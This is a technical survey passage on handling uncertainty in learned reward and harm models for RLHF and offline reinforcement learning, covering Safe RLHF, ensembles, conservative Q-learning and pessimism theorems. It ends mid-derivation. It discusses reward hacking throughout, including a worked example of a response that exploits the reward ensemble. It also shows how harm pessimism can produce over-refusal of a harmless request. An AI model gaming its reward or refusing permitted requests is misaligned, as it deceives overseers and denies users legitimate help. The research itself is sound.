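# Pessimism about reward or pessimism about harm: handling uncertainty in learned objectives

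## Learned estimates of benefit and harm, and what caution does to each

In reinforcement learning, a system, called the policy, produces actions, each action receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Nobody can write a formula for scoring a chatbot's responses, so developers learn the scoring from human judgements, often as two separate functions. A reward model scores how good or helpful a response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Developers then train the chatbot to achieve high reward while keeping its estimated harm, usually on average, below a limit.

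Both scores contain errors, and training tends to move a policy towards responses that those errors make look better than they are. The learned score can keep rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

A designer who does not fully trust learned estimates of reward and harm can adjust them. Reward pessimism lowers a reward estimate by an amount that depends on its uncertainty, harm pessimism raises a harm estimate, and double pessimism does both. The designer can also leave the estimates alone and give harm more weight. The choice affects both over-refusal, which is declining all or part of a harmless request, and overlooked harm, which is real harm that the learned estimate scores as acceptable.

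### From comparisons to scores

Annotators seldom grade responses one at a time. They see a prompt and two responses, and they pick the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a score R(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

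$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, trained so that the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. A cost model is trained the same way, except that annotators choose the more harmful of the two responses. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities. A cost model trained only on comparisons therefore has no natural zero point for setting a harm limit.

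Much later work starts from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that had annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for each quality. For example, if a user asked how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer would rank higher on helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks would rank higher on harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness alone and 67% on safety alone, but 62% when they had to give a single overall verdict. The safe and unsafe labels were also used to train the cost model, which scores harm, through extra terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

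The resulting scores were useful but far from exact. On test data from all three rounds of the project, the reward model scored the annotators' preferred response higher 74% of the time, and the cost model identified the more harmful response 70% of the time. The sign of the cost score matched the safety label in 86% of cases. Some of the error must come from the annotators, who often disagreed with each other, but a policy is trained on the scores regardless of where the error comes from.

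### Maximizing reward under a harm limit

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for everything a language model might write, so they settled for a limit on the average. In the form that later papers use, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \tau$$

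Here π is the policy being trained, C is the cost model's score and τ is the harm limit. The middle term is the KL penalty, which grows as π moves away from the reference policy π_ref, the model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty.

This is a simple case of a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a system that moves between states, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the chosen action, and collects a reward at each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs with limits. Its solution is the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total costs stay within the limits. A robot passes through many states, while a chatbot is usually treated as taking a single step, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action.

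Safe RLHF solves the problem by training the policy on R − λC, where the Lagrange multiplier λ sets the weight on harm. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, which rises while the average of C is above the limit and falls once it is below, giving helpfulness more influence again. Three rounds of this, with fresh annotations each time, reduced harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53% to 2.5% on the team's own evaluation prompts, according to crowdworkers' labels. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original.

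*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed penalty weight λ, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp((R − λC)/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The average estimated harm C under that policy never rises as λ rises, so a developer can find the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval. If the limit τ affects the solution, the average estimated harm at that λ equals τ.

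A policy whose estimated average harm is exactly at the limit has no margin for error. If the cost model underestimates harm even slightly, on average, over the responses the policy tends to produce, the true average exceeds the limit.

### Three things called uncertainty

The literature uses the word uncertainty for several different quantities, and a method that handles one of them can leave the others untouched.

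Harm varies across prompts and responses, even when every score is correct. Suppose that 99 responses have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 50. The average is 0.5, which is within a limit of 1.0, but one user in a hundred still receives a very harmful response. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing whole distributions of cost. It trains the policy to have lower costs than the reference policy across the distribution, with weights that can emphasise the worst responses. A version that counted only the worst tail produced 97% safe responses, against 93% for Safe RLHF. It reduced costs in the tail, but its average cost was somewhat higher. That test scored responses with the same cost model used in training. When GPT-4o-mini judged responses to HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful prompts, this version won 29% of its comparisons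 with Safe RLHF, lost 25% and tied the rest, so the two performed about equally.

Sampling error is a separate matter. A developer never observes a policy's average cost, only the average over a finite sample of responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, allow for this with an upper bound from Student's t-test:

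$$\text{upper bound} = \text{sample mean} + t \cdot \frac{\text{sample standard deviation}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where m is the number of sampled responses and t depends on the desired confidence. If individual costs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin at 90% confidence is about 1.3 points with 100 responses and 0.2 points with 4,000. Their procedure releases a policy only if the bound on held-out prompts is within the limit, and otherwise returns no policy at all. But the bound concerns cost as the learned cost model scores it. If the cost model gives low scores to some type of harm, it does so in 100 responses and in 4,000, and a larger sample only tightens the bound around the wrong number.

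Model uncertainty is doubt about the learned function itself, and more or better data would reduce it. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model outputs one number and no indication of how far to trust it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that getting such an indication requires an addition such as an ensemble or a Bayesian treatment of the last layer. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, typically from different random starting points, whose disagreement serves as the measure of doubt. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models with identical training that still gave different scores to the same responses, and attributes this to limited data and the randomness of optimization.

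Disagreement between ensemble members is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so two members can agree on every ranking but give scores ten points apart, which would look like high uncertainty. For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of four ways to estimate reward uncertainty, includes a training term that keeps each member's scores centred on zero. None of the four methods was consistently best across model sizes, datasets and starting models.

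On the harm side, *BCPPO* (2026) cautions that cost estimates may disagree because data are thin or training was unstable, so their disagreement does not prove that an action is unsafe. It also does not measure the randomness of outcomes. Agreement does not prove that an action is safe either, since models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake. More data will not settle a question on which people differ, so Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures disagreement among annotators separately from disagreement within the ensemble. The annotators in the experiments were simulated.

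### Lowering rewards and raising harms

Reward pessimism and harm pessimism are mostly responses to model uncertainty. In their simplest form they use the mean and standard deviation of an ensemble's scores for a given response:

$$R_{\text{low}} = \bar{R} - k\,\sigma_R \qquad\qquad C_{\text{high}} = \bar{C} + k\,\sigma_C$$

The designer chooses k, and k = 0 means no pessimism. *GEM* (2026) applies the reward rule to choosing actions in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the harm rule to predictions of future cost. Other ensemble rules include taking the lowest reward that any member gives.

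The two adjustments go in opposite directions because the dangerous errors are overestimates of reward and underestimates of cost. A policy optimized for high reward and low cost tends to choose responses with these errors. Choosing the best of many candidates makes this worse, since each additional candidate is another chance for a response to be selected because of an error in its favor.

If the errors were normally distributed and the standard deviations were accurate, the true reward would be above the lowered value 84% of the time with k = 1 and 98% of the time with k = 2. Neither assumption is safe. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an ensemble of five estimates the variance with a relative error of about 71%.

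### Four responses to one prompt

In an invented example of how the adjustments interact, a chatbot has four candidate responses to a prompt, and the harm limit is 1.0. The developer discards any response whose harm score exceeds the limit, then picks the remaining response with the highest reward score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) studies the reward part of such a rule, in which a system samples several responses and picks the one with the highest lower bound on its reward.

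One of the four candidates exploits the reward model. It might be a long, confident text with little content that some members of the ensemble score very highly and others do not. In the table, ± marks the standard deviation across the ensemble.

| Response | Reward | Harm | Reward, k = 1 | Harm, k = 1 | Reward, k = 2 | Harm, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
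| Cautious answer | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Full answer | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Exploiting answer | 7.0 ± 4.0 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

With no pessimism, all four responses are within the harm limit, and the exploiting answer is selected because it has the highest reward, 7.0. It is still selected under harm pessimism alone with k = 1. The full answer, the best of the non-exploiting responses, is ruled out because its harm rises to 1.3, while the exploiting answer stays well within the limit because the ensemble's harm estimates for it are all low. The problem with the exploiting answer is its reward estimate, which harm pessimism does not change.

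Reward pessimism alone cuts the exploiting answer's score from 7.0 to 3.0, so the full answer wins with 5.0. The full answer is the most useful of the honest responses, but also the riskiest. Its estimated harm is 0.8 ± 0.5, so if the errors are normal, there is about a 34% chance that its true harm exceeds the limit. Double pessimism excludes the full answer and lowers the exploiting answer's score, so the cautious answer wins with 3.5. Under the same assumption, the cautious answer has about a 9% chance of exceeding the harm limit.

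Increasing the weight λ on harm without adjusting either estimate works badly here. The exploiting answer has a higher estimated reward and a lower estimated harm than both the cautious answer and the full one, so it beats them at any λ. The choice changes only when λ exceeds 30, and then it switches from the exploiting answer to refusal.

These results depend on applying the harm limit to each response. Safe RLHF limits the average instead, so the exploiting answer's low harm score can offset the full answer's high one. With both adjustments at k = 1 and no KL penalty, the best policy under an average limit would give the full answer two thirds of the time and the exploiting answer one third of the time. The average raised harm is then exactly 1.0, and the average lowered reward is 4.3, higher than the cautious answer's 3.5.

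Under double pessimism, raising k does not move the choice steadily towards safer responses. The exploiting answer wins at first, and the full answer overtakes it at about k = 0.33. At 0.4 the harm limit excludes the full answer, and the exploiting answer wins again. The cautious answer overtakes it at about 0.86 and leads until 1.33, when the limit excludes the cautious answer too. The exploiting answer then leads until refusal overtakes it at about 1.54. The exploiting answer returns each time because pessimism about harm excludes an honest answer before pessimism about reward has lowered the exploiting answer's score enough. A designer can use a different k for each score. With k = 2 for reward and k = 1 for harm, the cautious answer wins by a wide margin.

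With k = 2 for both, double pessimism picks the refusal, even though it has by far the lowest estimated reward of the four, because both of its estimates are nearly certain. Doubling k worsens each of its scores by only a tenth of a point. The same change raises the cautious answer's harm score from 0.9 to 1.2, which is over the limit, although the best estimate of its harm is still 0.6. If that estimate is right and the request was harmless, uncertainty about the scores alone has caused an over-refusal. Refusals are short and much alike, so ensemble members may well agree more about them than about substantive answers. A rule that penalises disagreement would then favour refusing in general. How often this happens in trained systems would have to be measured.

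## Marking down uncertain rewards: the argument from offline reinforcement learning

A system that can try out actions tends to correct its overestimates, because it takes the action it overrated, gets a poor reward and lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed record, so an overrated action stays overrated. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) argues that most practical problems are offline, since experimenting in the real environment is often unsafe, illegal or costly. A chatbot being trained against a finished reward model is in a similar position, because it can produce new responses but no person judges them.

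### One good action and 999 bad ones

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 actions, each of which yields a reward of 0 or 1. One action yields 1 on 99% of tries, and the other 999 yield 1 on 1% of tries. The dataset contains 10,000 tries of the good action and one try of each of the others.

Picking the action with the highest recorded average fails almost every time. About ten of the bad actions will have returned a reward of 1 on their only try, so their average is 1.0, while the good action's average is about 0.99. The chance that at least one bad action has an average of 1.0 is over 99.99%.

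A pessimistic rule compares lower confidence bounds instead of averages. With a standard margin, set for 95% confidence across all 1,000 actions, the good action's lower bound is about 0.97. The lower bound of a bad action with one lucky try is below zero, so the rule picks the good action.

The example is lopsided, but Buckman and colleagues argue that real problems resemble it. The learner has to choose a whole policy, and a problem with many states has an enormous number of them. A grid of 64 squares with four possible moves on each has about 3 × 10^38 policies, even without counting those that act at random. Most policies are bad, and no dataset contains much information about most of them, so some bad policies will look excellent by luck.

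Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. It occurs even when every estimate is right on average. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers a set of actions that are all worth exactly zero, with normally distributed errors in the estimates. If every error has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5 among 10 actions, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. Errors would average out for an action fixed in advance, but not for the action with the highest estimate, because the same data produced both the errors and the choice.

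### Why overestimates cost more than underestimates

Buckman and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its estimated value. Let x* be the option that is truly best and x̂ the option with the highest estimate, which is the one the system picks. The regret is the value lost by picking x̂ instead of x*. For a finite set of options,

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \min_x \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat{f}(x)] \Big) \;+\; \max_x \Big( \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \Big)$$

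The bracket f(x*) − f(x) measures how much worse option x is than the best one, and f(x) − f̂(x) measures how far the estimate undervalues x. The minimum of their sum is small as long as at least one good option is not badly undervalued, however much the estimates undervalue the rest. The final term is the largest overestimate of any option, so a single large overestimate is enough to make it large.

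The proof splits the regret into two terms, f(x*) − f̂(x̂) and f̂(x̂) − f(x̂). Since x̂ has the highest estimate, f̂(x̂) is at least f̂(x) for every x. The first term is therefore at most f(x*) − f̂(x), which is the sum of the two brackets, [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]. The second term is the overestimate of the chosen option, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate over all options.

In the example with 1,000 actions, the good action is the best one and its estimate is nearly exact, so both brackets are about zero. The largest overestimate is 0.99, for a bad action that is worth 0.01 but has a perfect record. The theorem therefore allows a regret of about 0.99, and the actual regret is 0.98.

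Pessimism exploits this asymmetry by accepting more underestimation in exchange for less overestimation. Buckman and colleagues subtract an uncertainty penalty from each policy's estimated value and scale it by a number α between 0 and 1. If u(π) is an upper limit, valid with high probability, on the error in policy π's estimated value, their bound becomes

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \min_\pi \Big( [\text{value } \pi \text{ loses to the best policy}] + (1+\alpha)\,u(\pi) \Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\max_\pi u(\pi)$$

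Suppose the best policy has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the least known policy an uncertainty of 0.9. Without pessimism (α = 0), the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. With α = 0.5 it is 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6, and with α = 1 it is 0.2. At α = 1 the bound no longer includes the least known policy's uncertainty, but it includes the best policy's uncertainty twice, because the original estimate may already be 0.1 too low and the penalty lowers it by another 0.1.

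Raising α towards 1 cannot increase this bound, because no policy's uncertainty exceeds the largest one. But Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between the two extremes. This does not follow from the theorem, though it may well be true in practice, because a worst-case bound can be far from actual performance on a particular problem.

The size of the penalty matters less than how it varies between options. Subtracting the same large constant from every estimate removes all overestimation but doesn't help, because the ranking stays the same. A penalty helps only if it is larger for options with larger errors. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) show in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* that the regret is at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its lower bound, so a tighter valid lower bound gives a better guarantee. They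 compare a family of pessimistic rules that differ only in the shape of the confidence region, and one of them has a guarantee at least as good as all the others, up to logarithmic factors.

### Pessimistic value iteration

The method of Jin and colleagues applies the penalty to decisions that unfold over several steps. It estimates Q-values: the Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward to expect from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. The method starts at the last step, H, and works backwards. At each step h it computes

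$$\hat{Q}_h(s,a) = \big(\text{estimated reward now} + \text{estimated value of the next state}\big) - \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

and sets the policy to take the action with the highest result. It also keeps each Q-value between zero and the most reward that the remaining steps could bring. The penalty Γ must be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. Since the value of the next state already includes later penalties, doubt about a distant step lowers the appeal of the early actions that lead to it.

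When the penalty meets that condition, the policy π̂ that the method produces satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \;\le\; 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\big]$$

where V is a policy's expected total reward and the average on the right runs over the states and actions that the best policy π* would visit. With a modest number of separate states and actions, Γ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records. A hundred times as many records of the best policy's choices therefore cut the bound to a tenth. Records of any other choice have no effect on it. The system does not need to know in advance which choices those are, and it can outperform the people or programs that produced the data, provided that good choices appear often enough among the bad ones.

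Older guarantees required data on every state and action that a policy might reach. Pessimism needs only single-policy coverage, meaning that the data include everything that one optimal policy would do. Yin and colleagues call this arguably the weakest assumption under which a system can learn the optimal value accurately. Pessimism offers little if the data lack even this coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of results from 2018 to 2025, describes coverage as the binding constraint in offline learning. It advises developers to estimate coverage first and, where it is poor, to hold back deployment until more data are available.

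The guarantee also needs a penalty of the right size, and in practice a designer has to choose a multiplier for it. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which concerns sequences of medical treatment decisions, found that the performance of pessimistic value iteration was highly sensitive to that choice.

### Conservative Q-Learning

For a table of states and actions, a designer can calculate Γ from the number of records. Neural networks have no equally reliable formula. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by building pessimism into the loss that trains the Q-values:

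$$\min_Q \; w\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_D}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here D is the dataset, π_D is the behaviour policy that produced it, and w sets the strength of the pessimism. The squared term is ordinary Q-learning, whose target is the recorded reward plus the current estimate of what follows. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. For two actions with values 10 and 2, it equals about 10.0003. Minimizing it pushes down the highest Q-values in each state, while the term after the minus sign pushes up the Q-values of actions in the data. The two pushes largely cancel for a high-valued action that appears often in the data, but an action that nobody tried gets only the downward push.

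The lower bound covers less than the name suggests. With the downward push alone and a large enough w, every Q-value ends up below its true value. Adding the upward push gives up that guarantee. Under further conditions, including slow changes to the policy, the average Q-value over the actions the policy takes is still a lower bound, but individual actions that are common in the data can have Q-values that are too high. Kumar and colleagues chose this deliberately, because policy training uses the average and a lower bound on every action would underestimate more than necessary.

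Conservative Q-Learning did especially well on mixed data. On data combining random and expert behaviour from a simulated walking robot, it scored 91.1, where 100 is roughly expert level, while the best earlier method scored 2.7. On purely random data for the same robot, it scored 7.0 against 6.7. Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted with actual returns on three tasks. Conservative Q-Learning underestimated returns on all three, as intended, whereas the lowest prediction from an ensemble of Q-functions still tended to be too high.

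Underestimation also has drawbacks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, judged that this kind of penalty tends to be too conservative. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the method's performance on walking and running tasks fell as the share of random behaviour in the data rose.

### Staying close to the data

Another result of Kumar and colleagues suggests why random data might do this damage. They prove that a basic form of their method is equivalent to maximizing the return estimated from the data, minus a charge for departing from the behaviour policy. In each state the charge is proportional to

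$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_D(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

If the new policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy took half the time, this sum is 1. For an action taken 10% of the time it is 9, and for one taken 1% of the time it is 99. The sum depends on these proportions, not on the number of records. If an expert's action makes up 1% of a million records for some state, it has 10,000 observations and its value is well known, yet the sum is the same as for an action seen once in a hundred records. Adding random behaviour to the data makes the expert's actions a smaller proportion of it, which increases the penalty for copying them.

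Buckman and colleagues show that penalising departures from the behaviour policy is a form of reward pessimism with a very crude measure of uncertainty. The penalty treats any departure from the data as if it carried the largest possible error. More data never shrink that assumed error, so such a method may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited data. In a small grid world, their method with a count-based penalty approached the best policy as the dataset grew, while the method that penalised departures performed only somewhat better than imitation.

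The crude penalty can also stop the policy from learning from reward at all. In the form that Buckman and colleagues analyse, the policy exactly imitates the data whenever α is at least 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With a typical γ of 0.99, an α of 0.01 is enough.

The KL penalty in language model training works in much the same way, and it applies whether or not the reward model is accurate about the new responses. Two equally unusual responses receive the same penalty even if annotators have compared hundreds of responses like one of them and none like the other. An advantage of the KL penalty is that it needs no uncertainty estimate. Buckman and colleagues expected penalties based on real uncertainty to make this group of methods obsolete once someone found a sound way to compute uncertainty for neural networks. Reward model ensembles are one attempt to estimate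 that uncertainty.

### The case against

A worst-case analysis gives no reason to prefer pessimism at all. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study the choice of one action from a fixed record, with no states or later steps. Their rules rank each action by

$$\text{sample mean} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of observations of that action. This α runs from negative to positive: a negative value is pessimistic, zero is greedy, meaning that the rule takes the averages at face value, and a positive value is optimistic. Xiao and colleagues prove that all of these rules, within a suitable range of α, are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. In other words, no method has a much smaller regret on its worst problem.

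Suppose the data contain 10,000 observations of one action, which is worth 0.5, and a single noisy observation of another, which might be worth 0.9 or 0.1. A pessimistic rule chooses the first action and loses 0.4 if the second is worth 0.9. An optimistic rule chooses the second and loses 0.4 if it is worth 0.1, so the two rules have the same worst-case loss.

Jin and colleagues also prove a minimax result, this one in favour of pessimism, but they divide the regret by the uncertainty along the best policy's path. On this measure, a pessimistic rule loses little when it misses the best action because the data barely cover it. Xiao and colleagues defend pessimism similarly, by judging regret relative to how hard it is to predict the best action's value. On that criterion the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, and the greedy and optimistic rules are not. Both defences depend on the view that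 failing to find a good but poorly recorded option is excusable, and a designer who wants to discover such options has no reason to accept that view.

A more practical argument concerns how often each rule does better. If the data cover a good action well, the pessimistic rule will choose it or one nearly as good. Optimism does better when the data cover all the bad actions and few of the good ones, which is more unusual. Xiao and colleagues suppose that a random subset of k actions has plentiful data and each of the rest has one observation. The pessimistic rule then has a smaller regret bound than the optimistic rule with probability at least 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two actions and 99% for a hundred. The same argument favours pessimism over the greedy rule, and simulations of actual regret showed the same trend. A chatbot has far more than a hundred possible responses to choose from,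 and human comparisons usually include some decent ones, so conditions there seem to favour pessimism. But if annotators saw only mediocre responses to some type of request, a pessimistic system will tend to keep producing them.

As α becomes very negative in the rule above, the penalty outweighs the recorded rewards and the rule picks the action with the most observations. A designer cannot easily find the right strength by trial and error because, as Buckman and colleagues point out, that means running each candidate policy in the environment, which the offline setting forbids. In their experiments on a simplified version of the video game Freeway, a pessimistic method barely improved on imitation, while a method with no pessimism came close to the best possible score when the data mixed skilled and random play.

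Recent surveys still treat pessimism as the usual response to limited data. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, presents it as the remedy when data cover only some states and actions. The open difficulties are in the assumptions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) stresses that a system may be unable to learn the correct value function even when the family of functions it uses contains it. Steier notes that most offline guarantees assume the family does contain it, and that little is known about what happens otherwise. Applying a guarantee for linear models to arbitrary neural network features can give misleading confidence. The penalties in these theorems cover errors from having too few observations. If a reward model systematically overrates confident writing, a penalty based on the number of observations shrinks as data accumulate, but the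 overestimate remains.

### When harm has its own limit

All of these results concern a single score. Suppose that a designer combines reward and harm into R − λC, with a fixed weight λ. The asymmetry theorem then applies to the combined score, whose overestimate for any response is

$$(\hat{R} - R) + \lambda\,(C - \hat{C})$$

Underestimating harm by some amount therefore does the same damage as overestimating reward by λ times that amount, so the argument for lowering uncertain reward estimates applies equally to raising uncertain harm estimates. But the theorem would still only limit the loss in the combined score. With λ = 2, a response with a reward of 10 and a harm of 3 scores 4, and beats a harmless response with a reward of 3. If the harm limit is 1, the higher-scoring response is not allowed, but choosing it counts as no loss under the theorem.

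When each response must meet a separate limit on estimated harm, as in the earlier example of four candidates, the theorem covers only the choice among the responses that pass. If an overestimate of harm has removed the best acceptable response, no adjustment to the reward estimates will bring it back. If an underestimate has let a harmful response through, choosing it may count as a success, because its reward can exceed that of every acceptable response. Buckman and colleagues say that their guarantees concern expected reward and not safety.

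Reward pessimism can still change how much harm a system does, because it favours responses whose reward is well known. Such responses can be harmful. In Safe RLHF, for example, some dangerous answers ranked high for helpfulness. As a dataset gains more comparisons like these, the high reward of such answers becomes more certain, and reward pessimism lowers it less.

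## Reward model ensembles in language model training

Almost every response a chatbot writes during training is new, so a designer cannot judge the uncertainty of its reward by counting observations. The usual substitute is an ensemble of reward models, which gives each response several scores. The designer then needs a rule for combining those scores into the single number that training maximizes.

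### The mean, the worst case and the variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For a response with scores R₁ to R_K from K reward models, they are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i \qquad\quad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad\quad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - c\,\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the K scores and the designer chooses c.

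Averaging the reward models' scores is not pessimistic. Suppose four of five models score a worthless response at 0 and the fifth scores it at 10. Its mean score is 2, so it ranks above an honest response that all five score at 1. The worst-case rule gives the worthless response 0, and the variance penalty with c = 0.1 gives it 2 − 0.1 × 16 = 0.4, because its scores have a variance of 16. The honest response keeps its score of 1 under both rules, so it ranks above the worthless one.

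The worst-case rule prevents an overestimate as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, and it has no coefficient to tune. But a single member can rule out a good response by underrating it. The variance penalty uses all the scores. It quadruples if every gap between members' scores doubles, whereas a penalty based on the standard deviation would only double.

### Experiments with a gold model

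To detect overoptimization, an experimenter has to know the true quality of each response. Coste and colleagues used a design introduced by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large reward model, called the gold model, stands in for human annotators. The gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, picked the better response in each pair, and much smaller reward models were trained on its choices. The team then used the small models' scores to train a language model or select among its responses, and used the gold model to check whether quality had really improved.

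The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, but with different random seeds, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the examples. Human annotators often disagree, so the team also ran a version in which they flipped 25% of the gold model's choices at random.

The researchers tested two optimization methods. In one, best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. With reward models of 44 million parameters and n up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The researchers saw no overoptimization with the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but they did see it with the mean when the labels were noisy.

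The other method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold score was considerably lower.

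The disagreement within the ensemble suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized their mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy moved towards responses on which the members disagreed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a faulty reward does more damage when its error is larger or the KL penalty is weaker, and that ensembling reduces reward hacking. An ensemble that makes the reward more reliable therefore allows a weaker KL penalty, which leaves the policy more room to improve.

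These models were small even by the standards of 2023. Randomly flipped labels are also a mild form of error, because they do not consistently favour any type of response. A bias shared by all five members would be worse, because disagreement between them cannot reveal it, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves.

Five reward models also take up a lot of memory. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used one shared network with three output layers and took the lowest of the three scores. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, this performed about as well as three complete models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the worst-case rule to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on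 human comparisons without a separate reward model. The method treats the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference policy as its reward and, after a correction for each prompt, takes the lowest such value across an ensemble of policies.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single formula. They give the reward r of a response a probability distribution p and imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary pays for the change in proportion to the KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward, which they call the effective reward, is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

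$$\tilde{R} = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

To solve this, let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p·exp(−r/β)/Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Then r = −β log(Q*/p) − β log Z, and substituting this into the braces gives

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log Z$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The minimum is therefore at Q = Q*, and

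$$\tilde{R} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For an ensemble, the expectation is an average over the members. When β is very large, any change to p costs too much, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become almost free, and the effective reward approaches the lowest score of any member. Between these limits, expanding the logarithm gives

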